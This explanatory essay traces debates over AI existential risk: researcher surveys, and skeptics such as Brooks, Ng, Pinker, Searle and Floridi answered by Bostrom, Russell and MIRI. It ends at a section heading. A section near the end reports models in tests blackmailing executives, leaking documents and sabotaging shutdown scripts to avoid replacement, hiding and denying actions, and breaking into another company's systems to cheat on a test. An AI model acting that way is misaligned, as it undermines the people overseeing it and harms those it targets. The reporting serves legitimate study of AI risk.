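Grace's team asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years. When the team asked others for the probability of such machines in 40 years, the median was only 30 percent. The team also asked some people about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about the automation of all occupations. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of full automation was 90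 years away. That is inconsistent with the 40-year answer, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. The same inconsistency appeared in a much larger survey in 2023, when researchers put a 50 percent chance on machines that could do every task by 2047 and on the automation of all occupations by 2116.

Alexander noted in a Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 results that some experts were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20 percent chance by 2100. He concluded that "AI researchers are really unsure", which is a problem for anyone who cites them as an authority on dates. Researchers have also been badly wrong about some specific tasks. The median researcher in 2016 gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a famously hard mathematics contest for university students, within 35 years. AI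 systems did it within ten. More recent panels have made similar mistakes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 33 percent accuracy on a benchmark of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score on one recent set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

The 2016 survey is more informative about danger than Etzioni's because Grace's team asked about it directly. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The team also showed respondents Russell's own summary of the problem, in which a capable system pursues a flawed objective and protects itself in order to do so. Both sides can quote the results, since two thirds called this at least a moderately important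 problem, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on at the time as other problems in AI.

Many of them also thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons. Of 74 people who described the most important misunderstandings behind concerns about AI risk, 13 said people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven mentioned the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction.

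### Who answers, and what they leave out

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15 percent of those invited. Its results became the most quoted in the field, partly because it produced so many. One question asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in some equally lasting and drastic way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent, while very high answers from a minority raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a more alarming result from the same survey, that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 percent chance of consequences as serious as extinction. The lower figure, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*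 (2025) rounds to 38 percent, comes from a question that asked researchers to assume that AI able to outperform people at every task had already been built.

These numbers are compatible, because more than a third of a group can give 10 percent or more even when half give 5 percent or less. Skeptics will tend to quote the median, and worried campaigners to quote the share of researchers whose estimates exceed some threshold.

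Who takes part can affect a survey's result even more than the wording. The organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a nearly identical question, and the median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, so its answer is a poor guide to public opinion, but it shows how far self-selection can move a result. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey, as she usually does when strangers email asking her to do work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". The 2023 team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but worried members of each group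 may still have been more likely to reply.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other concerns. In the summer of 2024 the team instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered, "Our survey suggests not". The team first reported on the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

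That answer is stronger than the question supports. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about fake videos, which are certain to exist. No single worry reached 11 percent, so the same reasoning would imply that researchers are not concerned about misinformation either. Karanam acknowledged that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since others worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team put those answers, 4 percent of the total, in a separate category.

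The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also had a non-response problem. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7.6 percent started the survey, and their final analysis covers 4,260 replies, about 4 percent of those invited. They warned against reading too much into the results, but the survey does show that most respondents weren't thinking about extinction when nobody had brought it up. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

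The most relevant evidence for the years of the celebrity warnings is the 8 percent average from the most-cited authors in 2013 and the 5 percent median from 2016. Both figures are rough, but they make it hard to claim that people who worked in AI saw no danger. They also do not show that the typical researcher agreed with Musk. A researcher who gave extinction a 5 percent chance could have agreed with Gates that the subject was cause for concern, or with Hawking's 2014 article that it deserved more research, and still have found talk of summoning a demon absurd.

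Researchers' opinions since then are about a different technology. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, the process Good had imagined. Fourteen of them ranked it as a serious or primary risk, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). By then Hinton and Bengio had issued their own warnings. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can want that for many reasons besides extinction, and their answers in 2026 cannot show that Naam misjudged their views in 2015. But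 a skeptic who uses Naam's argument now has to check whether the experts still agree with Naam.

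## Was the danger too far off to work on?

Most of the AI researchers in these surveys thought human-level AI was decades away, and some skeptics concluded that nobody needed to work on its dangers yet. A distant date alone doesn't support that conclusion. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 80 years, they would still have to ask what they could do now and how long a defense would take to build.

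The too-far-off argument combines three claims: dangerous AI is distant, nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and there will be time to act later. Skeptics emphasized different claims. Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, argued mainly that the danger was distant and that people would have time to adapt. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, stressed that working on the danger would be unproductive. Yann LeCun thought people should discuss the danger but not act on it yet. The most confident claims about distance have since proved wrong, and it is now hard to maintain that nobody could do anything useful. We still don't know whether there will be enough time.

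### Brooks's case for centuries

On 11 November 2014 the robotics site Robohub published Brooks's essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He named nobody, but he was responding to a "spate" of speculation by famous people "who are in tech but not AI". He advised readers to relax, and thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years.

Brooks believed people had mistaken progress in one kind of learning for progress toward a mind. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, let a program recognize a cat in a photograph. But the program did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. It had no goals, and it could not explain what it knew or work out what would follow if its knowledge were false. Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need all these abilities,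 along with a good understanding of human motives.

He considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It starts on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors detect the sound of dirt in the suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle, because it has no idea that people exist, let alone that they have anything to do with the dirt or own the house. Attempts to give machines this kind of background knowledge had gone slowly. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years collecting millions of handwritten statements about the world, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of it from them.

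Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, an advance he credited mostly to better mathematics. He thought malevolent AI would require several much harder advances, which would take "most likely, centuries". AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, he wrote, if researchers were "spectacularly lucky".

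Brooks supported this with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. By his account, they found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". This is as good a reason to distrust a roboticist who says human-level AI will take centuries as it is to distrust anyone who says it will take 20 years.

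Brooks explained the error more carefully in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), his answer to Edge's annual question, which that year was about thinking machines. When a person does something well, we infer a wider competence, and we wrongly do the same for machines. Chess programs on laptops could beat any human player, but they could teach the game only by serving as an opponent, and they did not know they were playing a game. A program might correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it would also accept a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and it could not tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. He thought fearing runaway AI on this evidence was like seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting a starship.

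Brooks also admitted in that essay that image labeling had become much better than AI researchers would have predicted five years earlier. It relied on backpropagation, a thirty-year-old training method that many researchers had been sure had no future. So his own example showed that experts could badly underestimate a technique.

His longest treatment was *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, published on his blog in September 2017. One of the sins was assuming that rapid growth will continue. Brooks recalled that the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of that year held 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold anyone's whole music collection. He saw even less reason to expect steady growth in AI, because he regarded deep learning's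 success as an isolated event that nobody had predicted.

Brooks also gave two examples of things people can do that no AI system of the time could. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old could play. And a student can understand a one-page computer program a month into an introductory course. Since no AI could do even that, he thought machines were a long way from writing better AI than people could.

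### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the most quoted version of the argument that the danger was too far off. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few centuries, he said, people might have colonized Mars and be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he did not know.

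Ng argued that human-level AI was distant, using machine translation as his example. English-to-Chinese translation programs had been trained on nearly all the world's texts available in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people. He inferred that human brains learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

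In this first version, Ng used Mars to explain his own choice of work. By March 2016 he was applying the comparison to everyone. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him as telling a conference that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He did not mind others setting up committees to study the problem, but he did not want to be on one. A year later he repeated the comparison at Stanford and also made the present-harms argument, saying that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs (Lynch, 2017).

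The comparison to overpopulation on Mars suits a problem that builds up slowly and visibly and that people can correct after it appears, but Bostrom worried about a failure that would leave nobody able to correct it. The two problems also differ in how much has to happen first. A participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), noted that working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd because several other events must come before it. Nobody lived on Mars in 2015, but thousands of people already worked on AI, and Brooks later wrote that "general intelligence has always been the goal" of the field.

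LeCun's position was milder. According to another participant in the same discussion, he said in a video that human-level AI was not near, but agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues when it was. By this second-hand account, he thought there was some risk but that the public overestimated it, so he wanted people to talk about it without acting on it. His remark about preparing precautions, which Scott Alexander quoted, goes a little further. Either way, his view was much closer to the research letter he had signed than to Ng's remark about Mars.

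Stuart Russell argued in a comment on Edge in November 2014 that AI researchers should aim for systems that are provably aligned with human values, and that they would face this problem even with relatively unintelligent machines that work among people. Brooks later acknowledged a small example. Websites keep advertising flights to a city after someone has bought a ticket there, which he blamed on badly designed measures of success in the advertising software. He did not think this was a step toward catastrophe, and he called mathematical proof "a vain hope" because large teams working for years could not prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving theorems about them, though horses are stronger than humans and have desires of their own.

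Brooks was right that proofs about large AI systems would be extremely hard. Horses are a weaker example, because Bostrom feared machines that could plan better than people, which horses can't do. Proof was also only one kind of work, and other useful research was possible in the years when Ng could not see how to do any. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, and companies later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions.

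Ng's doubt was still partly justified. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks wrote that in 2018 he had "no idea" that the next big thing in AI would be large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. Safety researchers in 2015 did not know either, so they could not test their ideas on the systems that later mattered, and some of their work was bound to be about the wrong kind of system. Brooks now thinks that companies cannot release LLMs straight from training and that the most important work is "boxing in" what they say and do. He is concerned about false and foolish answers rather than extinction, but he no longer treats the control of AI as a problem for a later century.

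### Did anyone say the danger was near?

Russell also answered Brooks's "centuries" directly. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that an expert may declare something impossible only hours before the discovery that makes it possible.

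The story shows that even the best expert can be wrong to rule something out, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough in AI was likely. Experts have also been too optimistic. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool roughly 30 percent of questioners after five minutes of conversation, but a program reportedly reached that mark only in 2014. Szilard's idea also took time to lead to a weapon. The first atomic bomb exploded nearly twelve years later, but that is much less than a century, and physicists had plenty to do in the meantime.

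Russell did not say that superintelligence was near. He thought it enough to have a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Bostrom had likewise written that his case did not depend on an early date. A participant in the LessWrong discussion described MIRI as holding a similar view, that nobody could be confident of having enough time because nobody knew the date. On this view, Armstrong and Sotala's 95 guesses were a reason to start early. To answer these arguments, a skeptic had to show that the danger was certainly far off, and the study Brooks cited suggested that nobody could show this.

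Musk, however, said the danger was near. In November 2014 a comment appeared under his name below Jaron Lanier's talk on Edge and soon vanished, but the text survives in a LessWrong discussion, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. Musk wrote that AI was advancing at close to an exponential pace and that people without direct exposure to companies like DeepMind had no idea how fast. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, or ten years "at most". Some readers suspected a forgery, but according to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it. He had meant it as a private email to John Brockman, who ran the site.

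Some skeptics who attacked the idea of imminent danger were responding to claims that people had actually made. Byron Reese quoted the deleted comment in Entrepreneur magazine and replied that the kind of AI seen in films was "a century or more away". The comment cannot have prompted Brooks's essay, though, because Robohub published the essay three days before Lanier's talk appeared. According to Emerj, an AI research firm, Musk had said in October that machine intelligence was advancing "much faster than almost anyone realized", and Brooks could have been reacting to that vaguer remark.

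The ten years in Musk's forecast ended in November 2024 without a catastrophe. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that his phrase "something seriously dangerous" could cover anything from a stock-market crash to the end of the world. On the most natural reading, he was wrong and the skeptics were right to doubt him. He has since made a similar forecast in a July interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), where he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to lose control in ten. Armstrong and Sotala had already found the same habit of setting the date a fixed number of years ahead, though the intervals were usually longer.

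### The forecasts in late 2026

Brooks's forecasts are unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his January 2026 scorecard, he judged that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic. He updated the list that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The table compares some of these predictions, and his two tests from 2017, with the state of AI in late 2026.

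| What Brooks said | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI can answer everyday questions about a Frisbee photograph (2017) | Chatbots that accept images do so routinely |
| No AI understands a one-page program as well as a student after a month's study (2017) | AI writes and repairs large programs, and often finishes tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more |
| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 (2018) | Waymo, the market leader, planned to reach ten cities in 2026, with remote human help |
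| No robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks before 2028 (2018) | Brooks knows of no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| No robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048 (2018) | None exists |

Brooks has been right about machines that move around in the physical world, and his two statements from 2017 were true when he made them. But he offered the programming test as evidence that machines able to do AI research were very far off, and AI passed it within a few years. The case resembles Russell's story about Rutherford. By Brooks's own account, the key paper behind LLMs had appeared in June 2017, three months before he published his essay on the seven sins.

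The same is true of most of the abilities Brooks listed in 2014 as missing. Current systems can explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, reason about what would follow if a fact were false, and discuss human motives in detail. Nobody has built the malevolent AI he described, so his "centuries" could still turn out to be right. But he based that figure on how long he expected the missing abilities to take, and many of them took about a decade.

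Brooks can still reply that this is performance, not competence. In the January scorecard, he wrote that an LLM gives something that *sounds* like an answer, and he recalled that ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions that relied on nonexistent software functions. He acknowledged "real progress" in specialized coding assistants but called the field narrow. A year earlier, he had denied that AI was about to transform the work of programmers, doctors or scientists, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) noted in a post about the previous scorecard.

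The distinction is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a chatbot. It is less reassuring about danger, because a program can break into a computer without understanding what a computer is in the way a person does. Bostrom's argument does not require that kind of understanding either. Brooks's remaining AI forecasts are mostly about other things. He does not expect AI with a mouse's kind of continuous existence, in which no day repeats another, before 2030. He predicts that no robot before 2050 will understand its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people. In January 2026 the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik quoted Brooks's remark that even the dog-like robot is "so much harder than most people imagine".

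Ng used evidence from translation to argue that machines learn differently from people. He was right, but this difference did not make machines slow to catch up at translation or programming. They still need far more text than people do to learn a language, and Brooks puts the cost of training a new LLM in the billions of dollars. Companies produced capable systems anyway by spending more on data and computing power.

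### Would there be time to act later?

Even if AI has advanced faster than Brooks and Ng expected, people might still have time to respond as it becomes dangerous. Brooks made this case in 2017 under the heading "Hollywood scenarios". In a typical film, he wrote, the world is the same as today except for one astonishing invention. He argued that superintelligent machines would instead arrive in a world that already had long experience of slightly less intelligent ones. Before any evil machines there would be belligerent ones, and before those, "really grumpy" ones. People would adjust the machines and the world around them along the way.

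Brooks added that new technology spreads slowly. The US Air Force still flew bombers built in the early 1960s, and he had seen factories running software from 1990 because it worked and nobody wanted to touch it. He expected people to be "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come", so an AI that tried to convert the world's factories to making paperclips would have to wait for electricians to rewire them.

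In a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni listed developments that would serve as early warnings about AI, like the canaries that once alerted miners to gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test. Etzioni argued that by the time a machine passed the full test, it would be too late. In *Artificial Canaries*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone later tried to turn his idea into a systematic method for finding such signs.

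One of Etzioni's limited tests was the Winograd schema, a sentence that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a LessWrong post from the same year, pointed out that AI scores had already risen from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people. Language models now do about as well as people on such sentences. Self-driving taxis carry passengers in several cities but still depend on human helpers, and AI assists doctors without replacing them. Anyone using the list as an alarm would have found it hard to say when to act, because AI passed the language test while self-driving cars and AI doctors lagged behind.

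Brooks's expectation of gradual warning has partly come true. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* describes the incident. No one was killed, and researchers could study what had happened, which is how Brooks imagined people would learn. But his point about slow deployment is not very reassuring here, because the models acted through software and didn't need to change any physical equipment. If AI also speeds up AI research, a much more capable system could follow a warning like this one sooner than the decades he had in mind. Nobody yet knows whether the warnings will come early enough, because people have so far faced only systems they could still switch off.

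## Could a machine become superintelligent, and would it want to do harm?

Some skeptics argued that even a brilliant machine would have no motive to harm anyone, or that no machine could become superintelligent. If either claim is true, it matters little whether human-level AI arrives in ten years or three hundred.

### Why would a machine want power?

Steven Pinker made the best-known argument about motives in his reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge in November 2014. He wrote that gloomy visions of AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The passage appears in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive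 circuits" in one species of primate, and computers have no such history. He found it telling that few technologists imagined AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems but with no urge to annihilate anyone.

Yann LeCun made a similar argument without contrasting the sexes. "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc.," he said. He thought machines would have such destructive "emotions" only if people built them in. Russell quotes him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

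Pinker's premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the two men disagreed about intermediate goals. According to MIRI, two machines with unrelated final goals may still need many of the same things to reach them. Similarly, someone who wants to race yachts and someone who wants to feed the poor can both use more money. MIRI therefore thought it more useful to ask how often wild species treat humans as friends than how often intelligent men become tyrants, since an invasive species can wipe out its competitors without hating them.

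Stuart Russell gave the argument a mathematical form in his own comment on Edge. If a machine controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values when that improves its score even slightly. For example, a self-driving car whose only objective is to shorten the trip would drive as fast as the engine and the road allow, even though passengers also care about comfort and the safety of pedestrians. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

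By the same reasoning, a machine would resist being switched off, as Bostrom's pi machine would. Russell concluded that machines will acquire aims such as self-preservation "as subgoals of any objective we do build in". "Any" is too strong, because a machine that cannot affect its off switch, or whose task ends in a second, gains nothing by protecting itself. Bostrom had also listed conditions under which an agent would not expand without limit. LeCun was right that designers have choices, but he treated safety as the default, and a machine is safe by default only if its designers notice everything the objective leaves out.

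Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell accepted that it might understand perfectly well. But if the goal leaves that trouble out, understanding it gives the machine no reason to stop, just as becoming a better driver gives a self-driving car no reason to refuse addresses divisible by 17. Chatbots have since supported Brooks's case a little, because people can now give a machine a task in ordinary language and usually expect it to fill in what they left unsaid. But whether the machine acts on what it understands depends on its training.

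Pinker also argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with any serious risk. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail. The same objection applies to Brown and Duguid's earlier reply to Bill Joy.

### Etzioni's calculator

Oren Etzioni's objection is harder to answer. In December 2014 he argued that the popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. Expecting AI to pursue its own purposes, he wrote, "is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) introduces extracts from his argument as a refutation of "fear-mongering" by Musk and Hawking. Etzioni attributed the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant, and noted that no program could yet pass a fourth-grade science test.

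Etzioni explained the distinction between intelligence and autonomy more fully in a later lecture about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He said that AlphaGo does not know it has won, and called it a "fancy calculator" that analyzes possible moves. It is intelligent in the narrow way of a savant, but it is not autonomous. People expect the two to go together because they do in humans.

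MIRI and Russell can easily answer part of this, since Bostrom's pi machine never develops a purpose of its own. But Etzioni's point also applies to systems that have no goal. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what an agent with a goal has reason to do. A calculator has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt, and making it a million times faster does not give it one. Russell listed the inference that superhuman AI is safe because calculators have not taken over the world among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", but he did not attribute it to Etzioni. Etzioni's argument was better because he was separating two kinds of program and did not predict the behavior of one from the other.

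When SeekingEternity, in *[link] Etzioni*, shared the article on LessWrong, a commenter wrote that the argument depended on the meaning of "intelligence". If it means pursuing goals despite obstacles, an intelligent machine is an agent by definition. If it means finding good solutions in a large set of possibilities, "little follows". AlphaGo fits the second definition. It selects moves that lead to victory, but it can only choose where to put a stone, and no arrangement of stones will stop someone from unplugging it.

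So whether Etzioni's argument is reassuring depends on what people build. MIRI had predicted that companies would have economic reasons to make AI more general and better at planning, and that autonomy would follow. This has happened, and companies now sell AI agents that take a goal from a user, work out the steps, and then browse websites or write and run programs with little supervision. A working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency and treats agents as a separate source of risk. Etzioni's distinction is still useful to designers, because a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that acts, but it supports much weaker conclusions about AI in general than it did in 2014.

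### What have AI models done in tests?

Researchers can now test what such agents do when their goals conflict with what people want. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave 16 leading models from several companies harmless business goals and access to email in simulated offices. In some versions the model had information that the company planned to replace it or had changed its plans in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some runs, such as threatening to reveal an executive's affair or leaking documents to a competitor. The same year, the non-profit Palisade Research found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script while working through a list of math problems. One occasionally did so even after an instruction to let the shutdown happen. Other teams have found models hiding their actions and denying them when asked.

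These results count against LeCun's premise, since nobody deliberately gave the models an instinct for self-preservation. They are weaker evidence for Russell's explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes stories about rebellious computers and about people who fight to keep their jobs, so a model that resorts to blackmail may be imitating people instead of calculating what its goal requires. In that case, human psychology, including that of alpha males, would have entered the model through its training data without the builders intending it, which would still undermine Pinker's reassurance.

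The scenarios were also contrived. The experimenters often left a model few good options, and some models recognize that they are in a test and change their behavior. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test are a better example in one respect, because the company and the intrusion were real. Other people's computers were in the way of the models' goal, which resembles Russell's omitted variables on a small scale. Neither the tests nor the break-in shows a lasting ambition for power, and people use AI agents every day without such incidents.

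### Searle and the machine that understands nothing

The philosopher John Searle would have denied that these models wanted anything. His October 2014 essay in The New York Review of Books, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out excellent answers. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Applied to Bostrom, the argument runs roughly as follows:

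1. A computer only manipulates symbols according to formal rules.
2. Manipulating symbols does not by itself produce understanding or consciousness.
3. A system without consciousness has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. A superintelligence that set out to destroy us out of malice would need a real malicious motive.
5. Therefore superintelligent computers that rise up on their own are "not a real danger".

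Searle applied the third step strictly. He denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he argued that books and computers contain information only in a derivative sense that depends on conscious minds.

Searle also anticipated an objection: "Why isn't appropriate behavior enough?" He granted that it is enough for flying planes and winning at chess, but thought malice was different, because malice without consciousness is only an appearance. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that Searle "has this backwards". A self-driving car can run someone over whether or not it is conscious, which is why Google put so much effort into making its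 cars safe.

The fourth step is the weak one, because Bostrom did not fear malice. A reader can accept everything Searle believed about minds and still accept Bostrom's argument. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue's knight could crush them. They would want to know how good Deep Blue was at winning, and would not care whether it was "playing". MIRI also gave the real case of Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million without any malice. Bostrom had written in a footnote that whether a machine has "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns, but Searle did not mention the passage.

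Searle accepted that people could misuse computers. Describing this view in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine compared computers to other human tools, from fires to nuclear reactors. The comparison supports Bostrom's position more than Searle's, because a reactor can melt down even though it has no desires and nobody misuses it.

Lanier agreed that the machine's mind was beside the point, but reached the opposite conclusion to Hibbard's. In his Edge talk, he imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people at random. He said it would make no difference whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program sent them, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the program. Controlling the drones is sensible, but Lanier's argument holds only if the source of an attack doesn't affect how hard it is to stop, and a superintelligence like Bostrom's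 would be harder to outwit than teenagers. MIRI replied that, by Lanier's reasoning, humans would rule the planet because of their hands.

### Floridi: possible, but not worth the worry

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, agreed with Searle that computers neither think nor know anything, but did not think Searle had proved that they never could. He divided the debate into two churches and thought both were wrong. The "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is coming, while the "AItheists", such as Searle, believe that real AI is impossible.

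The celebrities' warnings plainly prompted Floridi's reply. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he explained that he used to find the subject funny, like people in tinfoil hats. Then Gates, Hawking and Musk joined in, and he wrote that "such testimonials have managed to transform a joke into a real concern". He reworked the essay for the magazine Aeon as *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), which quotes all three men at length before answering them.

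Floridi argued that nobody has any idea how to begin building true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. He said rapid growth in computing does not fill this gap, since growth that looks exponential often levels off. He borrowed a joke from The Economist about turkeys, whose average weight had risen from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30. If the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet in 6,000. He also argued that a mere possibility does not deserve concern. Superintelligence would put us in deep trouble if it appeared, but so would the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He concluded that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". In a passage of the Aeon version quoted by the blog New Savanna (2017), he told readers not to "lose sleep" over the possible arrival of an ultraintelligence.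 His example of real AI was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours.

The turkey analogy is a good answer to anyone who relies on Moore's law, but Bostrom did not rely on it. The Four Horsemen comparison is less apt, because thousands of people are trying to build intelligent machines. Not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will. MIRI pointed out that a well-informed person in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that airplanes would exist within 60 years, but had no basis for being confident that they were centuries away. Floridi's premise about the brain was true but did not matter much, because engineers later built language models without first finding out how the brain works.

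Floridi's own account of technology also weakens his conclusion. He wrote that devices outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster", because people have rearranged the world to suit them. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without thinking. If machines can outperform people without understanding, their lack of understanding sets no obvious limit on what they can do, and Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a machine can do. Floridi later moved toward this view. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which he calls AI a radically new kind of agency, able to solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Bostrom's defenders had already made much the same point about Deep Blue.

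In 2015, Floridi offered to eat a plate of eggplant, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known Turing test contest by July 2018. No program did, but within about ten years of his offer, chatbots could pass for people in short written conversations.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

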